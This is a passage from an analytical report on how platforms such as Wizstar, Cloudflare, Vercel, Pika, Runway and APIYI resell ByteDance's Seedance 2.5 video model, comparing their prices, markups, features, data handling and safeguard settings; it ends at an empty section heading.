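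Wizstar mainly sells avatars, which are computer-generated presenters. A customer uploads a photo or video of a person, adds a voice sample and types a script, and the software produces a video of that person speaking. Businesses can also have an avatar talk with customers in real time or present products in a live stream. According to a promotional article on the Indonesian news site Tirto, Wizstar can adapt videos into more than 75 languages.

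Two weeks before it adopted Seedance 2.5, the company named its main customers in PR Newswire's *Wizstar Helps Businesses Scale Digital Operations with End-to-End AI Avatar Solutions* (2026). Samsung shows avatar presentations in its mobile app. Midea, a Chinese home appliance maker expanding in Europe, uses avatars to present its products. Leapmotor, a Chinese electric car maker, has an avatar modelled on its chief operating officer.

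Wizstar claims that this last avatar raised lead conversion by 44% and cut the cost of winning a customer by 64%. If 44% more leads became customers and nothing else changed, the cost per customer would fall by only about 31%. The cost of each lead must also have fallen by almost half. Wizstar doesn't explain that drop or say what period it measured.

The company issues its press releases from New York but doesn't identify its owner in them, and most of the customers it names are Chinese. Some of the video it sells "abroad" may therefore be advertising that Chinese brands make for foreign markets.

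On 5 August, Wizstar announced in *Wizstar Among the First to Integrate Seedance 2.5* (PR Newswire, 2026) that it would be "among the first" platforms with Seedance 2.5. It called the model "upcoming" but immediately started offering paid early access. The API was still two days away, but ByteDance had already published its prices, so Wizstar could calculate its cost per second before setting its own terms.

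Wizstar announced the launch on 7 August in PR Newswire's *Wizstar Launches Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3* (2026), about nine hours after the API opened and three hours after OiiOii's announcement. Wizstar's claim to be "among the first" was fair, and more modest than Bidnex's claim to be first.

### What the $0.99 offer could cost Wizstar

Customers could unlock Seedance 2.5 by paying $0.99 or taking out any Wizstar membership. In the first announcement, both options came with a bonus of at least 30 seconds of video generation credits. The second announcement lists the $0.99 payment, then a membership, "which also includes" the 30 seconds of credits, so the bonus might come only with a membership. It also omits the words "a minimum of".

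If the $0.99 did include the credits, a customer could spend them all on 30 seconds of Seedance 2.5. At ByteDance's list price, that video would cost Wizstar $3.08 at 480p or $6.93 at 720p, which is $2.09 or $5.94 more than the customer paid. The customer would pay 3.3 cents a second, about a third of the list price at 480p and a seventh at 720p.

Wizstar would make that loss only if customers can spend the credits on Seedance 2.5, and it didn't say in either announcement whether they can. They probably can, because MiniMax H3 was free and nobody needed credits for it, although Wizstar could have meant the bonus for avatar videos.

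The "30 seconds" must also mean 30 seconds of Seedance 2.5. Studios usually charge more credits per second for expensive models. ByteDance's own site, Dreamina, offers four Seedance models that draw on the same pool of credits, and mini uses the fewest credits per second. One Wizstar user calculated a cost of "roughly 1 credit per second", according to comments collected by hunted.space, a site that tracks launches on the product-discovery website Product Hunt. The comment appeared under a launch of Wizstar's avatars, so the rate probably applies to avatar videos.

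If Wizstar counted the bonus at that rate, a customer would get 30 credits, which might buy far less than 30 seconds of Seedance 2.5. The $0.99 covers 9.6 seconds of the model at 480p or 4.3 seconds at 720p. Wizstar would therefore break even by charging about three credits a second at 480p and seven at 720p:

| What the customer gets for $0.99 | Cost at list price | Wizstar's loss |
|---|---|---|
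| 30 seconds at 720p | $6.93 | $5.94 |
| 30 seconds at 480p | $3.08 | $2.09 |
| 30 credits, at 3 credits a second for 480p | $1.03 | $0.04 |
| 30 credits, at 7 credits a second for 720p | $0.99 | none |

Unused credits would also reduce the loss. At 480p, Wizstar would cover its costs if customers used a third of their seconds on average. A discount from ByteDance is a less likely explanation, since it would have to be 68% at 480p and 86% at 720p.

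Even the largest of these losses would be reasonable for a promotion. Wizstar would be paying about $6 to attract someone who had already entered payment details and might buy a membership. ByteDance later offered a larger subsidy on Dreamina, where the first month cost $0.29. The month's 1,575 credits buy about 42 seconds of Seedance 2.5 at 720p, worth almost $10 at the API's list price.

### MiniMax H3 as the free alternative

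MiniMax released H3 at the end of July, within a day or so of Seedance 2.5's debut in ByteDance's apps. H3 makes clips with sound, up to 15 seconds long and at up to 2K resolution. Wizstar offered H3 free "with unlimited access for all platform users".

That offer could easily cost more than the Seedance one. *MiniMax H3*, Vercel's price page for developers, lists the model from $0.08 a second, and Atlas Cloud charged $0.14 a second at 2K in August. At those prices, a 15-second clip costs $1.20 or $2.10. Five such clips at the lower price would cost Wizstar $6.00, slightly more than the worst case for a $0.99 customer, and the user could still make more.

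Wizstar must have paid less than that, or limited how much people could make. MiniMax may have given it a low price. OiiOii was selling H3 in China for about $0.015 a second during a promotion, less than a fifth of Vercel's lowest price, which suggests MiniMax was helping studios promote its new model. At $0.015 a second, a 15-second clip would cost Wizstar about 22 cents.

Wizstar could also have reduced the cost by running H3 on its own machines, which it cannot do with Seedance 2.5. MiniMax promised to release H3's weights, which would let other companies run the model without paying MiniMax for each clip. The reseller Segmind's *MiniMax H3* reported after the launch that the weights were not yet out. vLLM's *MiniMax H3*, a guide from an open-source project that makes software for running AI models, now describes H3 as open-weight and explains how to set it up. The weights may have come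 too late for Wizstar's launch on 7 August, but they could have made a free offer cheaper to continue.

"Unlimited" use may also have had conditions. Dreamina warns in a pricing guide that unlimited plans can come with fair-use limits, slower processing, or a cap on how many videos a customer can generate at once. Dreamina sells credits and has an interest in making these plans look worse, but putting free users in a queue would be an obvious way to control the cost.

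The different prices show that Wizstar expected people to pay for Seedance 2.5. It described the model as being for "high-end video creation" and for users who "require more advanced" features, and its announcement of 5 August didn't mention H3. But Wizstar made that decision before its customers had tried both models, so it is better evidence of Seedance's reputation than of its quality. Seedance 2.5 also cost $0.23 per second at 720p, well above either price for H3, so it made sense to give away H3 whichever model customers preferred.

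The free model also offered a higher resolution, up to 2K, while Seedance 2.5 stopped at 720p that day. Both models produced sound. The $0.99 bought editing of selected parts of the picture and clips longer than 15 seconds, such as a 25-second scene without a cut. A shop that needed only a ten-second clip of a rotating kettle had little reason to pay.

### AI Inspo: the same model with fewer functions

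AI Inspo is a Hong Kong-based website for making video, images and music. On 13 August, it announced in Send2Press' *Seedance 2.5 Now Available on AI Inspo for 30-Second AI Video Generation* (2026) that it had offered Seedance 2.5 since 7 August. The 7 August date is AI Inspo's own claim, but it is plausible because several other platforms also offered the model by then.

The site also offers Veo 3 from Google, Kling 3.0 from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and MiniMax H3. Veo 3 was no longer Google's newest video model, and Leadde's price guide from early August covered the newer Veo 3.1.

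AI Inspo advertised Seedance 2.5 for text-to-video, in which the user describes a scene, and image-to-video, which starts from a picture. Both came with sound, and users could set the length, frame shape, camera movement and resolution. The announcement also says the model can combine text, images, video and audio as references, but doesn't make clear whether AI Inspo's customers could use all of them. It doesn't mention clip extension or editing, although ByteDance Seed presents editing as one of the model's main strengths.

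Leaving out video input would make the service easier to price. A studio that accepts only text and pictures avoids ByteDance's charges for input video, so it can show customers a fixed number of credits for each length and resolution before they generate a clip. But its customers lose a large part of what distinguished Seedance 2.5 from cheaper models, and what they get for the higher price is mostly longer clips.

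AI Inspo twice called its workspace "cost-effective" in the announcement but didn't give prices or say how many free credits new users would get. A five-second 480p clip costs $0.51 at list price, so the free credits probably covered one or two clips at most.

Other studios' prices give an idea of what customers might pay. *Seedance 2.5 Pricing*, a comparison by the video platform Higgsfield, covers Dreamina, Higgsfield itself, Runway, OpenArt and Magnific. On each platform's cheapest plan that included the model, an eight-second clip at 1080p cost between $6.27 and $13.06. The same clip costs about $4.55 at the presumed BytePlus list price for 1080p, so the five platforms charged between 38% more and almost three times as much.

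The comparison isn't neutral or complete, because Higgsfield competes with the other four and larger plans often make credits cheaper. Still, it includes Dreamina, ByteDance's own site, which charged at least 38% more on its entry plan than companies paid through the API. A studio buying at the API's list price could match the lowest price in the comparison and keep about 27% of it before paying for staff and servers. Introductory offers like Dreamina's $0.29 month are much harder to match.

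### What a studio sells when its rivals have the same model

AI Inspo's main selling point was that customers could use several models without switching between services. This is convenient because different models suit different shots and one balance of credits covers them all, but it is also easy to copy. OpenArt's *AI Art Generator* advertises more than 100 models "all in one place" and says that over eight million creators trust the service. A studio with a few well-known models can't compete on choice.

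Clear pricing is another way to attract customers. *MixVio* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a studio of the same name that offers Veo, Seedance and Kling, shows the cost in credits before each run, and doesn't charge for failed runs. BytePlus doesn't charge for failed Seedance runs either, so not charging for them costs the studio little.

Topview AI, based in Singapore, focuses more on directing tools. Its Film Studio, launched in July, lets users plan a film shot by shot, arrange a scene in 3D, move the camera, and change the lighting or a character's expression. Seedance 2.5 is one of several models available there, and gen-ai.news' *It's More Than an AI Clip Tool* (2026) notes that users can compare different models' results in the same workspace. A separate tool, Drama Studio, helps writers keep track of characters and settings across episodes.

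These tools are harder to build than a menu of models, but they overlap with what Seedance 2.5 already does. Both Film Studio and Seedance can revise part of a clip without remaking the rest, and Film Studio's 3D scenes resemble the "white models" that Seedance accepts. Some of what Topview sells may therefore be an easier way to use functions that its competitors can also buy from ByteDance. Series planning depends less on any one video model, so it should keep its value when a better model appears.

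Topview reported five million registered users and about one million videos a day in Media OutReach Newswire's *Singapore-headquartered Topview AI expands filmmaking tools as creators take AI into series* (2026). It said 40% of its users make films and dramas. These figures cover all its tools and models, so they don't show how many people used Seedance 2.5. Registered users also include people who tried the site once and left.

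Wizstar is in a stronger position than AI Inspo because its avatars and business software don't depend on having a model that others lack. If Samsung has built Wizstar's avatars into its app, replacing them takes more work than choosing another video model from a menu. When Wizstar launched on Product Hunt on 21 August, two weeks after adding Seedance 2.5, it was the site's top product of the day. It promoted accurate lip movements, natural gestures and avatars that customers could reuse in different languages, and its launch post didn't mention Seedance.

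## Cloudflare: the model in an American developer catalog

Cloudflare sells access to software developers, who call Seedance 2.5 from their own programs, while Wizstar and AI Inspo sell finished clips to people who want videos. Cloudflare labels the model "Third-party", which means that it passes each request to ByteDance and returns the result. The model doesn't run on Cloudflare's own machines, although the company introduced its AI products in May with the words "Run AI models on Cloudflare's global network".

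### Hosted models and third-party models

Cloudflare has two products for using AI models. Workers AI runs models on graphics processors that Cloudflare manages. AI Gateway sends requests to other companies' models, logs the requests and tracks their total cost.

The catalog lists models labeled "Cloudflare-hosted" alongside third-party models. The names of Cloudflare-hosted models start with "@cf/", as in "@cf/zai-org/glm-5.2", a language model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The names of third-party models start with the maker's name, as in "bytedance/seedance-2.5". Developers use the same command for both, so little in their code shows where a model runs.

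Cloudflare did host one ByteDance model, an image generator called Stable Diffusion XL Lightning, which it could do because ByteDance had released the weights. ByteDance has not released the weights of Seedance 2.5, so Cloudflare can only pass requests on. Cloudflare planned to retire Stable Diffusion XL Lightning on 20 November, according to *Cloudflare AI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that republishes software companies' announcements.

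Cloudflare (2026) explained in April that when several companies offer the same model and one of them fails, AI Gateway can switch to another. Seedance 2.5 has no such backup, because every seller depends on ByteDance's servers. Cloudflare can repeat a failed request up to five times, with at most five seconds between attempts, but that only helps with a brief fault.

### The merger of 7 August

On 7 August, the day ByteDance opened its API, Cloudflare combined Workers AI and AI Gateway under one interface. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) describes a shared way to call hosted and third-party models, with one prepaid balance for both.

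Much of this existed before Cloudflare added Seedance 2.5. Developers who build on Cloudflare's servers had been able to call third-party models with the Workers AI command since 16 April. On 21 May, Cloudflare added an interface for programs that run elsewhere. Developers could also already use prepaid credits for third-party models.

The main change in August was that the same credits could also pay for hosted models. Customers who used them this way could send 50 requests a minute to the most advanced hosted models, instead of 20. Customers who only wanted Seedance 2.5 gained almost nothing from the merger.

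Cloudflare's merger of Workers AI and AI Gateway probably fell on the same date as ByteDance's launch by coincidence, since nothing else links the two. *Unifying Workers AI and AI Gateway into a single AI control plane*, Chen and Lu's account of the change for Cloudflare, doesn't mention ByteDance, Seedance or video, and its examples all use text models. The changelog entry doesn't mention them either. ByteDance's expected launch date had also moved several times in July, which would have made it awkward to plan around. Cloudflare may have known in advance when the API would open, since ByteDance was already a supplier, but that would help explain a quick listing rather than the merger.

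### From ByteDance's first listings to Seedance 2.5

On 16 April, Cloudflare named ByteDance among the companies supplying models through AI Gateway. Cloudflare then offered more than 70 models from at least 12 companies. By 26 May the catalog had 137 models, including ByteDance's Seedream image models and video models from Google, Runway, Alibaba and MiniMax. Seedance 2.0 had a page by 2 June, labeled "Proxied", Cloudflare's earlier term for third-party models.

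Cloudflare's changelog has no entry for Seedance 2.5, and there is no evidence for the exact day the model was listed. A search index held a copy of the model's page from 13 August, so the listing was up by then, six days after the API opened on 7 August.

The new listing was more complete than the old one. According to the fields in Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0*, the older model's page, developers could send much less reference material than that model accepts:

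| Reference material | Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's limit | Seedance 2.0 on Cloudflare, June | Seedance 2.5, ByteDance's limit | Seedance 2.5 on Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9 | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Videos | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Audio clips | 3 | none | 10 | 10 |

Cloudflare also limited Seedance 2.0 to 12 seconds, although the model could make 15-second clips. With Seedance 2.5, developers got the full set of references that ByteDance Seed had announced, as well as editing and extension. They could therefore use Cloudflare's version to build a product with more features than AI Inspo had advertised to its customers.

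Resolution was the exception. APIYI offered 1080p on 28 August, but Cloudflare's page still listed only 480p and 720p on 21 September, more than three weeks later. Cloudflare had sold 1080p video from Seedance 2.0, so it didn't object to 1080p in general. Someone at Cloudflare probably has to update the list of permitted settings by hand. Developers who rely on a catalog may have to wait for it to be updated after ByteDance releases a feature.

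The listing is poor evidence of demand because Cloudflare doesn't say how often developers call Seedance 2.5. In April it wrote that most of its traffic came from large customers running their own custom models, which suggests that catalog models were a small part of the business, at least then.

### What a developer sends and gets back

Cloudflare's sample request for the golden retriever clip sets only the model name, description, length and resolution. Most other required fields have default values, such as the frame rate, which is fixed at 24 frames a second. The length has no listed default, which should prevent an unexpectedly long clip like the one APIYI got in its test.

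Cloudflare limits the description to 2,000 characters. According to 凤凰网, Seedance 2.5 can follow long descriptions that give instructions for particular seconds of the video. For a 30-second clip, the limit allows about 67 characters, or roughly a dozen English words, per second. That is enough for "she turns to the window and the camera moves in", but users would have to shorten a detailed script.

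Developers can leave out the description if they supply reference material, and a sound recording alone is enough. The audio clips in a request can total up to 30 seconds, the same limit as for video. Developers can also set the first frame, or both the first and the last, and the model fills in the rest. The finished clip then takes its aspect ratio from those images, even if the developer requested a different one.

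Two of the settings do less than their names suggest. One is supposed to keep the camera still, but Cloudflare notes that ByteDance doesn't support it and that it has no effect. The other is the seed, a number that makes results repeatable in many image and video models. Cloudflare described it as a way to get reproducible results with Seedance 2.0, but warns that the same seed may not produce the same video with Seedance 2.5. This makes testing ideas cheaply at 480p less useful, because the 720p version of a good test may look different.

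Cloudflare's sample reply shows the status "Completed" and a web address for the video. ByteDance's own API first returns a task number, which the developer must use to check on the video, so Cloudflare presumably does the checking. The developer's program still has to wait, for nearly four minutes if Segmind's figure applies here too. Cloudflare doesn't state how long the address will work. Since ByteDance deletes its own files after 24 hours, a careful developer would save the video at once.

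The sample reply also lists the source of the key as "Unified", Cloudflare's name for billing through its own credentials. ByteDance's customer is therefore Cloudflare, and the developer doesn't need a ByteDance account. Cloudflare's sample pictures come from a BytePlus web address that names a Southeast Asian region, which suggests that Cloudflare buys from ByteDance's cloud business for customers outside China. The address doesn't show where ByteDance generates the videos.

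### The 5% fee

Cloudflare gives no price on its Seedance 2.5 page. According to Cloudflare's *Pricing*, the company generally charges the same price as the model's maker and adds 5% when a customer buys credits, so $100 of credits costs $105.

A developer pays about $11.24 per million tokens, compared with ByteDance's list price of $10.70. With video input, the rate rises from $6.40 to $6.72. A five-second clip at 720p costs $1.21 instead of $1.16, and a 30-second clip costs $7.28 instead of $6.93. For $105, a developer can make 14 30-second clips and have a little credit left over.

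Cloudflare charges the fee when customers buy credits, so they also pay it on credits they never use. A customer who buys $100 of credits and uses only half has in effect paid a 10% fee on the half they used.

A small developer who spends $200 a month on video would pay a modest $10 fee to avoid another account and another bill. A studio that spends $50,000 a month would pay $2,500, and might get a volume discount by going to BytePlus directly.

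Cloudflare also lets customers avoid the fee by using their own account with a model's maker. According to Cloudflare's *Unified Billing* (2026), AI Gateway first looks for a key in the request, then for one that the customer has stored, and uses Cloudflare's own account only if it finds neither. Customers may not be able to use their own account for Seedance 2.5, because none of the six services that Cloudflare listed in August for direct calls belongs to ByteDance.

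Spending limits are more useful for video than for text because a single bug can cause a program to order hundreds of expensive clips. Since June, developers have been able to set a daily budget for each user or model, provided Cloudflare knows the model's price. Cloudflare's example limit of $50 a day for one model would let each user make seven 30-second clips at 720p.

### Safeguards and the watermark

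ByteDance almost certainly runs the face and deepfake detection on uploaded images, which can block even pictures of computer-made characters. Cloudflare doesn't say outright who runs it, but the approved way past it is to use ByteDance's library of trusted avatars.

The setting that uses this library covers only pictures, and developers have to turn it on. A company like Wizstar, whose presenters are meant to look real, would probably need it for every request that starts from a presenter's portrait. The setting wouldn't help if the company supplied a video of the presenter instead. Cloudflare doesn't explain how ByteDance tells a realistic avatar from a photograph of a real person.

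Developers can choose to add a watermark to the video, but it is off by default, so anyone who copies Cloudflare's sample request gets a clip without one. Viewers then depend on the developer or whoever publishes the video to tell them it came from an AI model.

Cloudflare's own optional filter, Guardrails, uses Meta's safety model Llama Guard to check requests and replies. The version Cloudflare uses reads only text, so it could catch a written request for something harmful but can't check an uploaded face or a finished video.

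Under Cloudflare's *Service-Specific Terms* (2026), customers accept the terms of the model's maker, and Cloudflare doesn't have to cover claims that arise from using the model, such as a film company's lawsuit over a clip that resembles one of its characters. Cloudflare can also suspend a customer's service immediately if it suspects a breach of the maker's rules.

### What happens to uploaded data

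Cloudflare's strongest privacy promises apply only to models it hosts. In *Data usage*, Cloudflare promises to delete what customers send to Workers AI once it has delivered the answer, with some exceptions. It also warns that other providers reached through AI Gateway may keep what customers send them under their own terms. The 24 August version, *Data usage* (2026), lacks that warning, so developers who read the page in the first weeks after the launch didn't see it.

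Under the terms Cloudflare already had in June, customers who use a third-party model instruct Cloudflare to send their data to the model's maker. They also accept that two of Cloudflare's usual contracts, on personal data and on security, don't apply. A European shop that uploads an employee's photograph to make an advertisement would therefore have to rely on ByteDance's terms for how the photograph is handled.

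Cloudflare's Zero Data Retention setting sends requests through services that don't keep the material, but in August it worked only for OpenAI and Anthropic. When a developer turns it on and calls another company's model, Cloudflare sends the request under the normal arrangements instead of rejecting it. A developer using Seedance could therefore think the setting protected the pictures, when they would still go to ByteDance without that protection.

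By default, AI Gateway also logs the full request and reply, which would include any picture the developer puts directly into the request instead of linking to it. Developers can turn off this part of the log and keep only details such as the cost and the time taken, but that doesn't affect any copy ByteDance keeps.

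## Vercel, Pika and other API sellers: how much they add to the price

Many other companies sell Seedance 2.5 to developers. Their prices are easier to compare than the studios' because most of them bill by the video token, as ByteDance does. Vercel charges ByteDance's list price. Pika and Segmind add about 5%, and Cloudflare's fee on credits adds about the same. Runway sets its own price per second, which is about 30% above ByteDance's list price at 720p.

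### What each seller charges

These rates apply to requests without video input. The clip prices assume 108,000 tokens, the number ByteDance's formula gives for five seconds at 720p.

| Seller | Date of price (2026) | Per million tokens | Five seconds at 720p | Above list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BytePlus | August | $10.70 | $1.156 | |
| Vercel | 7 August or later | $10.70 | $1.156 | 0% |
| Pika | before 16 September | $11.235 | $1.213 | 5.0% |
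| Segmind | late August or later | $11.263 | $1.216 | 5.3% |
| APIYI | 31 August | $12.60 | $1.361 | 17.8% |
| Runway | 7 August | $13.89, converted from $0.30 a second | $1.500 | 29.8% |

The BytePlus figure comes from CometAPI's *Seedance 2.5 API pricing*. CometAPI itself charged $0.231 a second at 720p in late August, the same as the list price.

Pika's and Segmind's prices differ by less than three cents per million tokens, probably because Pika adds 5% to ByteDance's price, while Segmind keeps 5% of what the customer pays.

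Segmind quotes $1.227 for the five-second clip, and APIYI measured $1.372. Both prices are a cent higher than those in the table because they include the extra frame that ByteDance seems to bill for. Pika's and Vercel's customers presumably pay for that frame too.

Segmind originally charged less. Its *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing* describes the purchase of five clips at $10.97 per million tokens, 2.5% above list. The 30-second clip cost $7.118, less than the $7.167 predicted by Segmind's per-second rate. The extra frame in each clip explains the difference, which the article attributes to rounding. Segmind calculated its per-second rate from a five-second clip, so the rate includes an extra frame for every five seconds, but a 30-second clip has only one.

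Segmind later raised its markup to about 5% but did not update its per-second tables, which still put a five-second clip at $1.19. The increase came after 25–28 August, because the tables include 1080p and Segmind (2026) dates its first listed 1080p rates to those days. Budgets based on the tables will be about 3% too low.

### Vercel: list price and a mistaken promise of 4K

Vercel mainly hosts websites and apps. Its *AI Gateway Pricing* states that its gateway has "no markup and no platform fee on tokens". The same document describes payment fees, so a customer's total bill can still exceed the list price.

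ByteDance's terms and privacy policies still apply to customers who use Seedance 2.5 through American companies such as Vercel and Cloudflare. Vercel's option to prevent data retention isn't available for the model.

Vercel also advertises "native 4K" on its model page and answers "Yes" when the page's Q&A asks whether the model is really 4K. ByteDance's API offered only 480p and 720p when it opened, and Vercel's list of settings goes only up to 1080p. The claim may come from the mistaken news reports in June.

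Vercel's launch announcement doesn't mention 4K, and its examples use 1080p. Runway added 1080p on 15 August, so Vercel probably wrote or revised the announcement around then or later. The 7 August release date on the model page may therefore be when ByteDance released its API rather than when Vercel listed the model.

A 4K request that APIYI tried failed immediately and without a charge, so a developer who believed the 4K claim would have lost no money by testing it.

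Vercel advertises up to 50 reference files, but its table of limits allows 30 images, ten videos and one audio clip, a total of 41. ByteDance itself accepts ten audio clips. Vercel customers who want separate voice samples for three characters would have to combine them into one file or use another seller.

A slow video can also lead to a second charge. Vercel's software waits five minutes for a video by default, though the company's example for a 30-second clip extends this to ten. APIYI says most clips take two to five minutes, so a slow one could exceed the default. CometAPI warns that the job may still be running after a program stops waiting, and that sending the request again can create a second charge. For a 30-second clip at 720p, that would be another $6.93, the same amount that a 5% markup would add to the price of 20 such clips.

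### Pika and the 1080p discount

Pika develops its own video models, so ByteDance is both a competitor and a supplier. Pika sells developers nearly the whole ByteDance range: four versions of Seedance, four Seedream image models and a sound generator. It adds 5% to the price of each version of Seedance. The image prices are round numbers, such as $0.04 for a picture from Seedream 4.5, so Pika may add nothing to them.

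Selling a competitor's model makes sense if the developer would otherwise buy it elsewhere. Pika earns about six cents on a five-second Seedance 2.5 clip at 720p. It also keeps the developer's account, and the developer may use Pika's own models for other work. The risk is that developers who came for Pika's models try Seedance and prefer it.

Pika's temporary discount on 1080p is the best evidence that ByteDance sometimes helps its resellers lower their prices. Pika and BytePlus offered a rate of $9.36 per million tokens until 16 September, which Pika advertised as 24% off. Pika's normal price would therefore be about $12.29, or 5% above the presumed list price of $11.70.

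Since $9.36 is 20% below the list price, BytePlus most likely cut its price by 20% and Pika dropped its 5% markup. If so, ByteDance covered $2.34 of the discount per million tokens and Pika covered about 59 cents. The price of a five-second clip at 1080p fell from $2.99 to $2.27. During those weeks, a token cost less at 1080p than at 720p, although a 1080p clip was still more expensive.

Pika was probably not the only reseller with such an offer. Apiframe's price comparison of 20 August mentions a 1080p promotion at Atlas Cloud. But Segmind's older tables, which it must have published in late August or later, put 1080p at about 2.5% above the normal list price. Either ByteDance offered the discount only to some sellers, or Segmind got it and kept the difference.

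### Runway: a higher price and a smaller margin than before

Runway, another video company with its own models, sells Seedance 2.5. According to its *API Changelog & Updates* (2026), Runway added the model on 7 August at 480p and 720p, charging 30 credits a second for 720p. Runway's *API Pricing & Costs* prices a credit at one cent, which confirms the reported $0.30 a second.

The markup varies a lot with the settings:

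| Seedance 2.5 on Runway | Runway's price per second | List price per second | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | $0.20 | $0.10 | 95% |
| 720p | $0.30 | $0.23 | 30% |
| 1080p | $0.68 | $0.57 (estimated) | 20% |

Cheap drafts are therefore a much worse deal on Runway than on Pika or Vercel. Runway's markup is also higher on requests with video input. It charges half price for each second of input and full price for the output, while ByteDance applies its lower rate to both. A five-second clip at 720p with five seconds of reference video costs $2.25 on Runway and $1.38 at ByteDance's list price.

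Still, Runway makes less on Seedance 2.5 than on Seedance 2.0. By November it charged $0.30 a second at 720p for both, while ByteDance's list price was about $0.15 for Seedance 2.0 and $0.23 for Seedance 2.5. If Runway pays list price, it keeps about 15 cents a second on Seedance 2.0 and seven cents on Seedance 2.5. Runway also charged about double the list price for Seedance 2.0 fast and mini. It may have decided that customers wouldn't accept double the list price for Seedance 2.5 too, which would have been $0.46 a second.

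Runway's 4K price helps estimate ByteDance's. Releasebot's *Runway API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates Runway's 4K option to 11 November and gives its price as $1.10 a second. ByteDance would charge $1.19 if it reduced its 4K rate as much as it did on Seedance 2.0. Unless Runway is selling at a loss or has a discount, ByteDance's list price must be lower than $1.19. If Runway's markup is 20% to 30%, the list price would be about $0.85 to $0.92 a second.

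Developers pay $5.44 through the API for an eight-second clip at 1080p. On Runway's website, the same clip cost $13.06 with the Standard plan, the highest price in Higgsfield's comparison. With Runway's $95 Max plan, it matched the API price.

### APIYI's three prices in four days

APIYI added Seedance 2.5 on 28 August, three weeks after the API opened. It then changed its price twice by 31 August:

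| Notice | Per million tokens | Five seconds at 720p | Compared with BytePlus's list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIYI, 28 August | $8.28 | $0.90 | 23% below |
| APIYI, 30 August | $12.42 | $1.35 | 16% above |
| APIYI, 31 August | $12.60 | $1.37 | 18% above |

APIYI calculates each price by multiplying the number in Volcano Engine's yuan price list by a fixed factor, usually 0.18, and charging the result in dollars. At the exchange rate APIYI uses, seven yuan to the dollar, a factor of 0.18 makes its price 1.26 times the official one.

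APIYI calculated its first price, $8.28, by multiplying 0.18 by 46, the list price in yuan of the older Seedance 2.0. Volcano Engine's price for Seedance 2.5 was 70 yuan, or about $10, so APIYI was probably losing money on every clip. Two days later, APIYI raised the factor to 0.27 to make up for the wrong starting number. On 31 August, it went back to 0.18 and applied it to the correct 70 yuan, which gives $12.60. APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 and the 2.0 family share the SeeDance2 group (0.18x)* (2026) presents this last change mainly as a simplification, because customers could again use one key for all the Seedance models.

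A 30-second clip at 720p cost $5.37 on the first day and $8.18 three days later, an increase of 52%.

APIYI's 18% markup falls mostly on customers who don't get a deposit bonus. The company adds 10% or 20% to deposits, depending on the amount. With the 20% bonus, $12.60 of usage costs $10.50, which is 2% less than BytePlus's list price. With the 10% bonus, it costs $11.45.

### Two model names and a second source of supply

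Developers request Seedance 2.5 from APIYI as "doubao-seedance-2-5-260628", the name ByteDance uses on Volcano Engine. The BytePlus name is "dreamina-seedance-2-5-260628". AIsa's *dreamina-seedance-2-5-260628* describes another seller that uses the BytePlus name and charges $11.235, the same as Pika.

APIYI says it uses the mainland service of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud in China, and "not the BytePlus international edition". Its prices are multiples of the yuan rates, and it attributes part of its markup to Chinese value-added tax. Its name for the model also suggests that it buys from the mainland service, though this would be weak evidence alone because resellers can choose their own model names. Runway, for instance, uses "seedance2_5".

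The day after Volcano Engine began its one-month discount on Seedance 2.0 mini and fast, APIYI's *Seedance 2.0 mini / fast price cut* (2026) announced price cuts ending on the same date, citing an "upstream pricing adjustment". A five-second mini clip at 720p then cost about $0.25 on APIYI and $0.40 on Pika.

APIYI accepts connections from outside China, so a developer abroad can use the Chinese supply without an account at either of ByteDance's clouds. This saves little money on Seedance 2.5, because the list prices in the two markets are within a few percent of each other. The attraction is easier access, since APIYI doesn't ask for identity documents or the 200-yuan deposit that it says Volcano Engine requires. It also includes a library for storing approved characters, which it says costs other customers at least 100,000 yuan a year.

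None of this proves that ByteDance has approved sales abroad through its Chinese cloud. APIYI calls its supply "official", but that could mean only that its requests reach the real Volcano Engine service. The model name also doesn't show how many foreign customers APIYI has. The model names on the two clouds both end in 260628, so the clouds probably run the same version.

### How a seller can live on 5%

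Pika adds 5% to the price, which comes to 5.8 cents on a five-second clip at 720p. It would have to sell about 17 million of these clips to earn $1 million from the markup. Card companies typically take around 3% of an online payment, or nearly four of those six cents, and Pika also has to pay for servers and support. Vercel doesn't add as much as 5%.

A 10% volume discount from BytePlus would triple Pika's earnings per clip without changing what customers pay. BytePlus already negotiates prices for Seedance 2.0 through AWS Marketplace, so it may well do the same for Seedance 2.5, but there is no direct evidence that any of these sellers has such a deal. APIYI says Volcano Engine gives no discount on Seedance, though that claim also helps APIYI justify its own prices.

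Sellers also earn a little from prepaid balances. Vercel's *AI Gateway pricing* explains that requests draw on credits bought in advance, and Runway, Segmind and APIYI work in a similar way. The interest is trivial, since $100 held for a month at 4% a year earns 33 cents. Unused credits bring in more. If a customer pays $105 for $100 worth of video and never uses 5% of it, the seller owes ByteDance $95 and keeps $10 instead of $5.

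Vercel and Runway most plausibly make money from Seedance users by selling them other products. Seedance on Vercel accepts reference pictures only as web links, and Vercel tells developers to put their files on its own storage service first. A developer who builds a video app this way may also pay Vercel to host it. Vercel's paid extras for the gateway would earn almost nothing from video. CostBench's *All Vercel AI SDK Plans & Pricing* lists one, a control over which model suppliers a team can use, at $0.10 per 1,000 successful requests. A thousand five-second clips cost $1,156, so the extra would bring in less than 0.01% of that.

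Runway can earn more from processing a Seedance clip than from selling it. Its Ruby tool converts finished video from any model to HDR, a format with a wider range of brightness, for $0.20 a second. That is almost three times the $0.07 Runway keeps on a second of Seedance 2.5 at 720p, and it doesn't have to pay ByteDance for the conversion.

Other sellers simply charge more. In its August comparison, Apiframe listed these prices per second at 720p:

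| Seller | Price per second | Above list price |
|---|---|---|
| Apiframe | $0.29 | 25% |
| EvoLink | $0.293 | 27% |
| WaveSpeed | $0.36 | 56% |
| fal.ai | $0.473 | 105% |

Apiframe's price comparison left out Vercel and Pika, both cheaper than its own service. It included Atlas Cloud at $0.134 a second, but that was a "start-from" rate, so it probably applied to 480p. If so, it was 30% above list price rather than 42% below. Apiframe calls itself an official BytePlus partner, but its customers paid about 20% more than Pika's for the same clip.

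## How ByteDance reaches customers outside China

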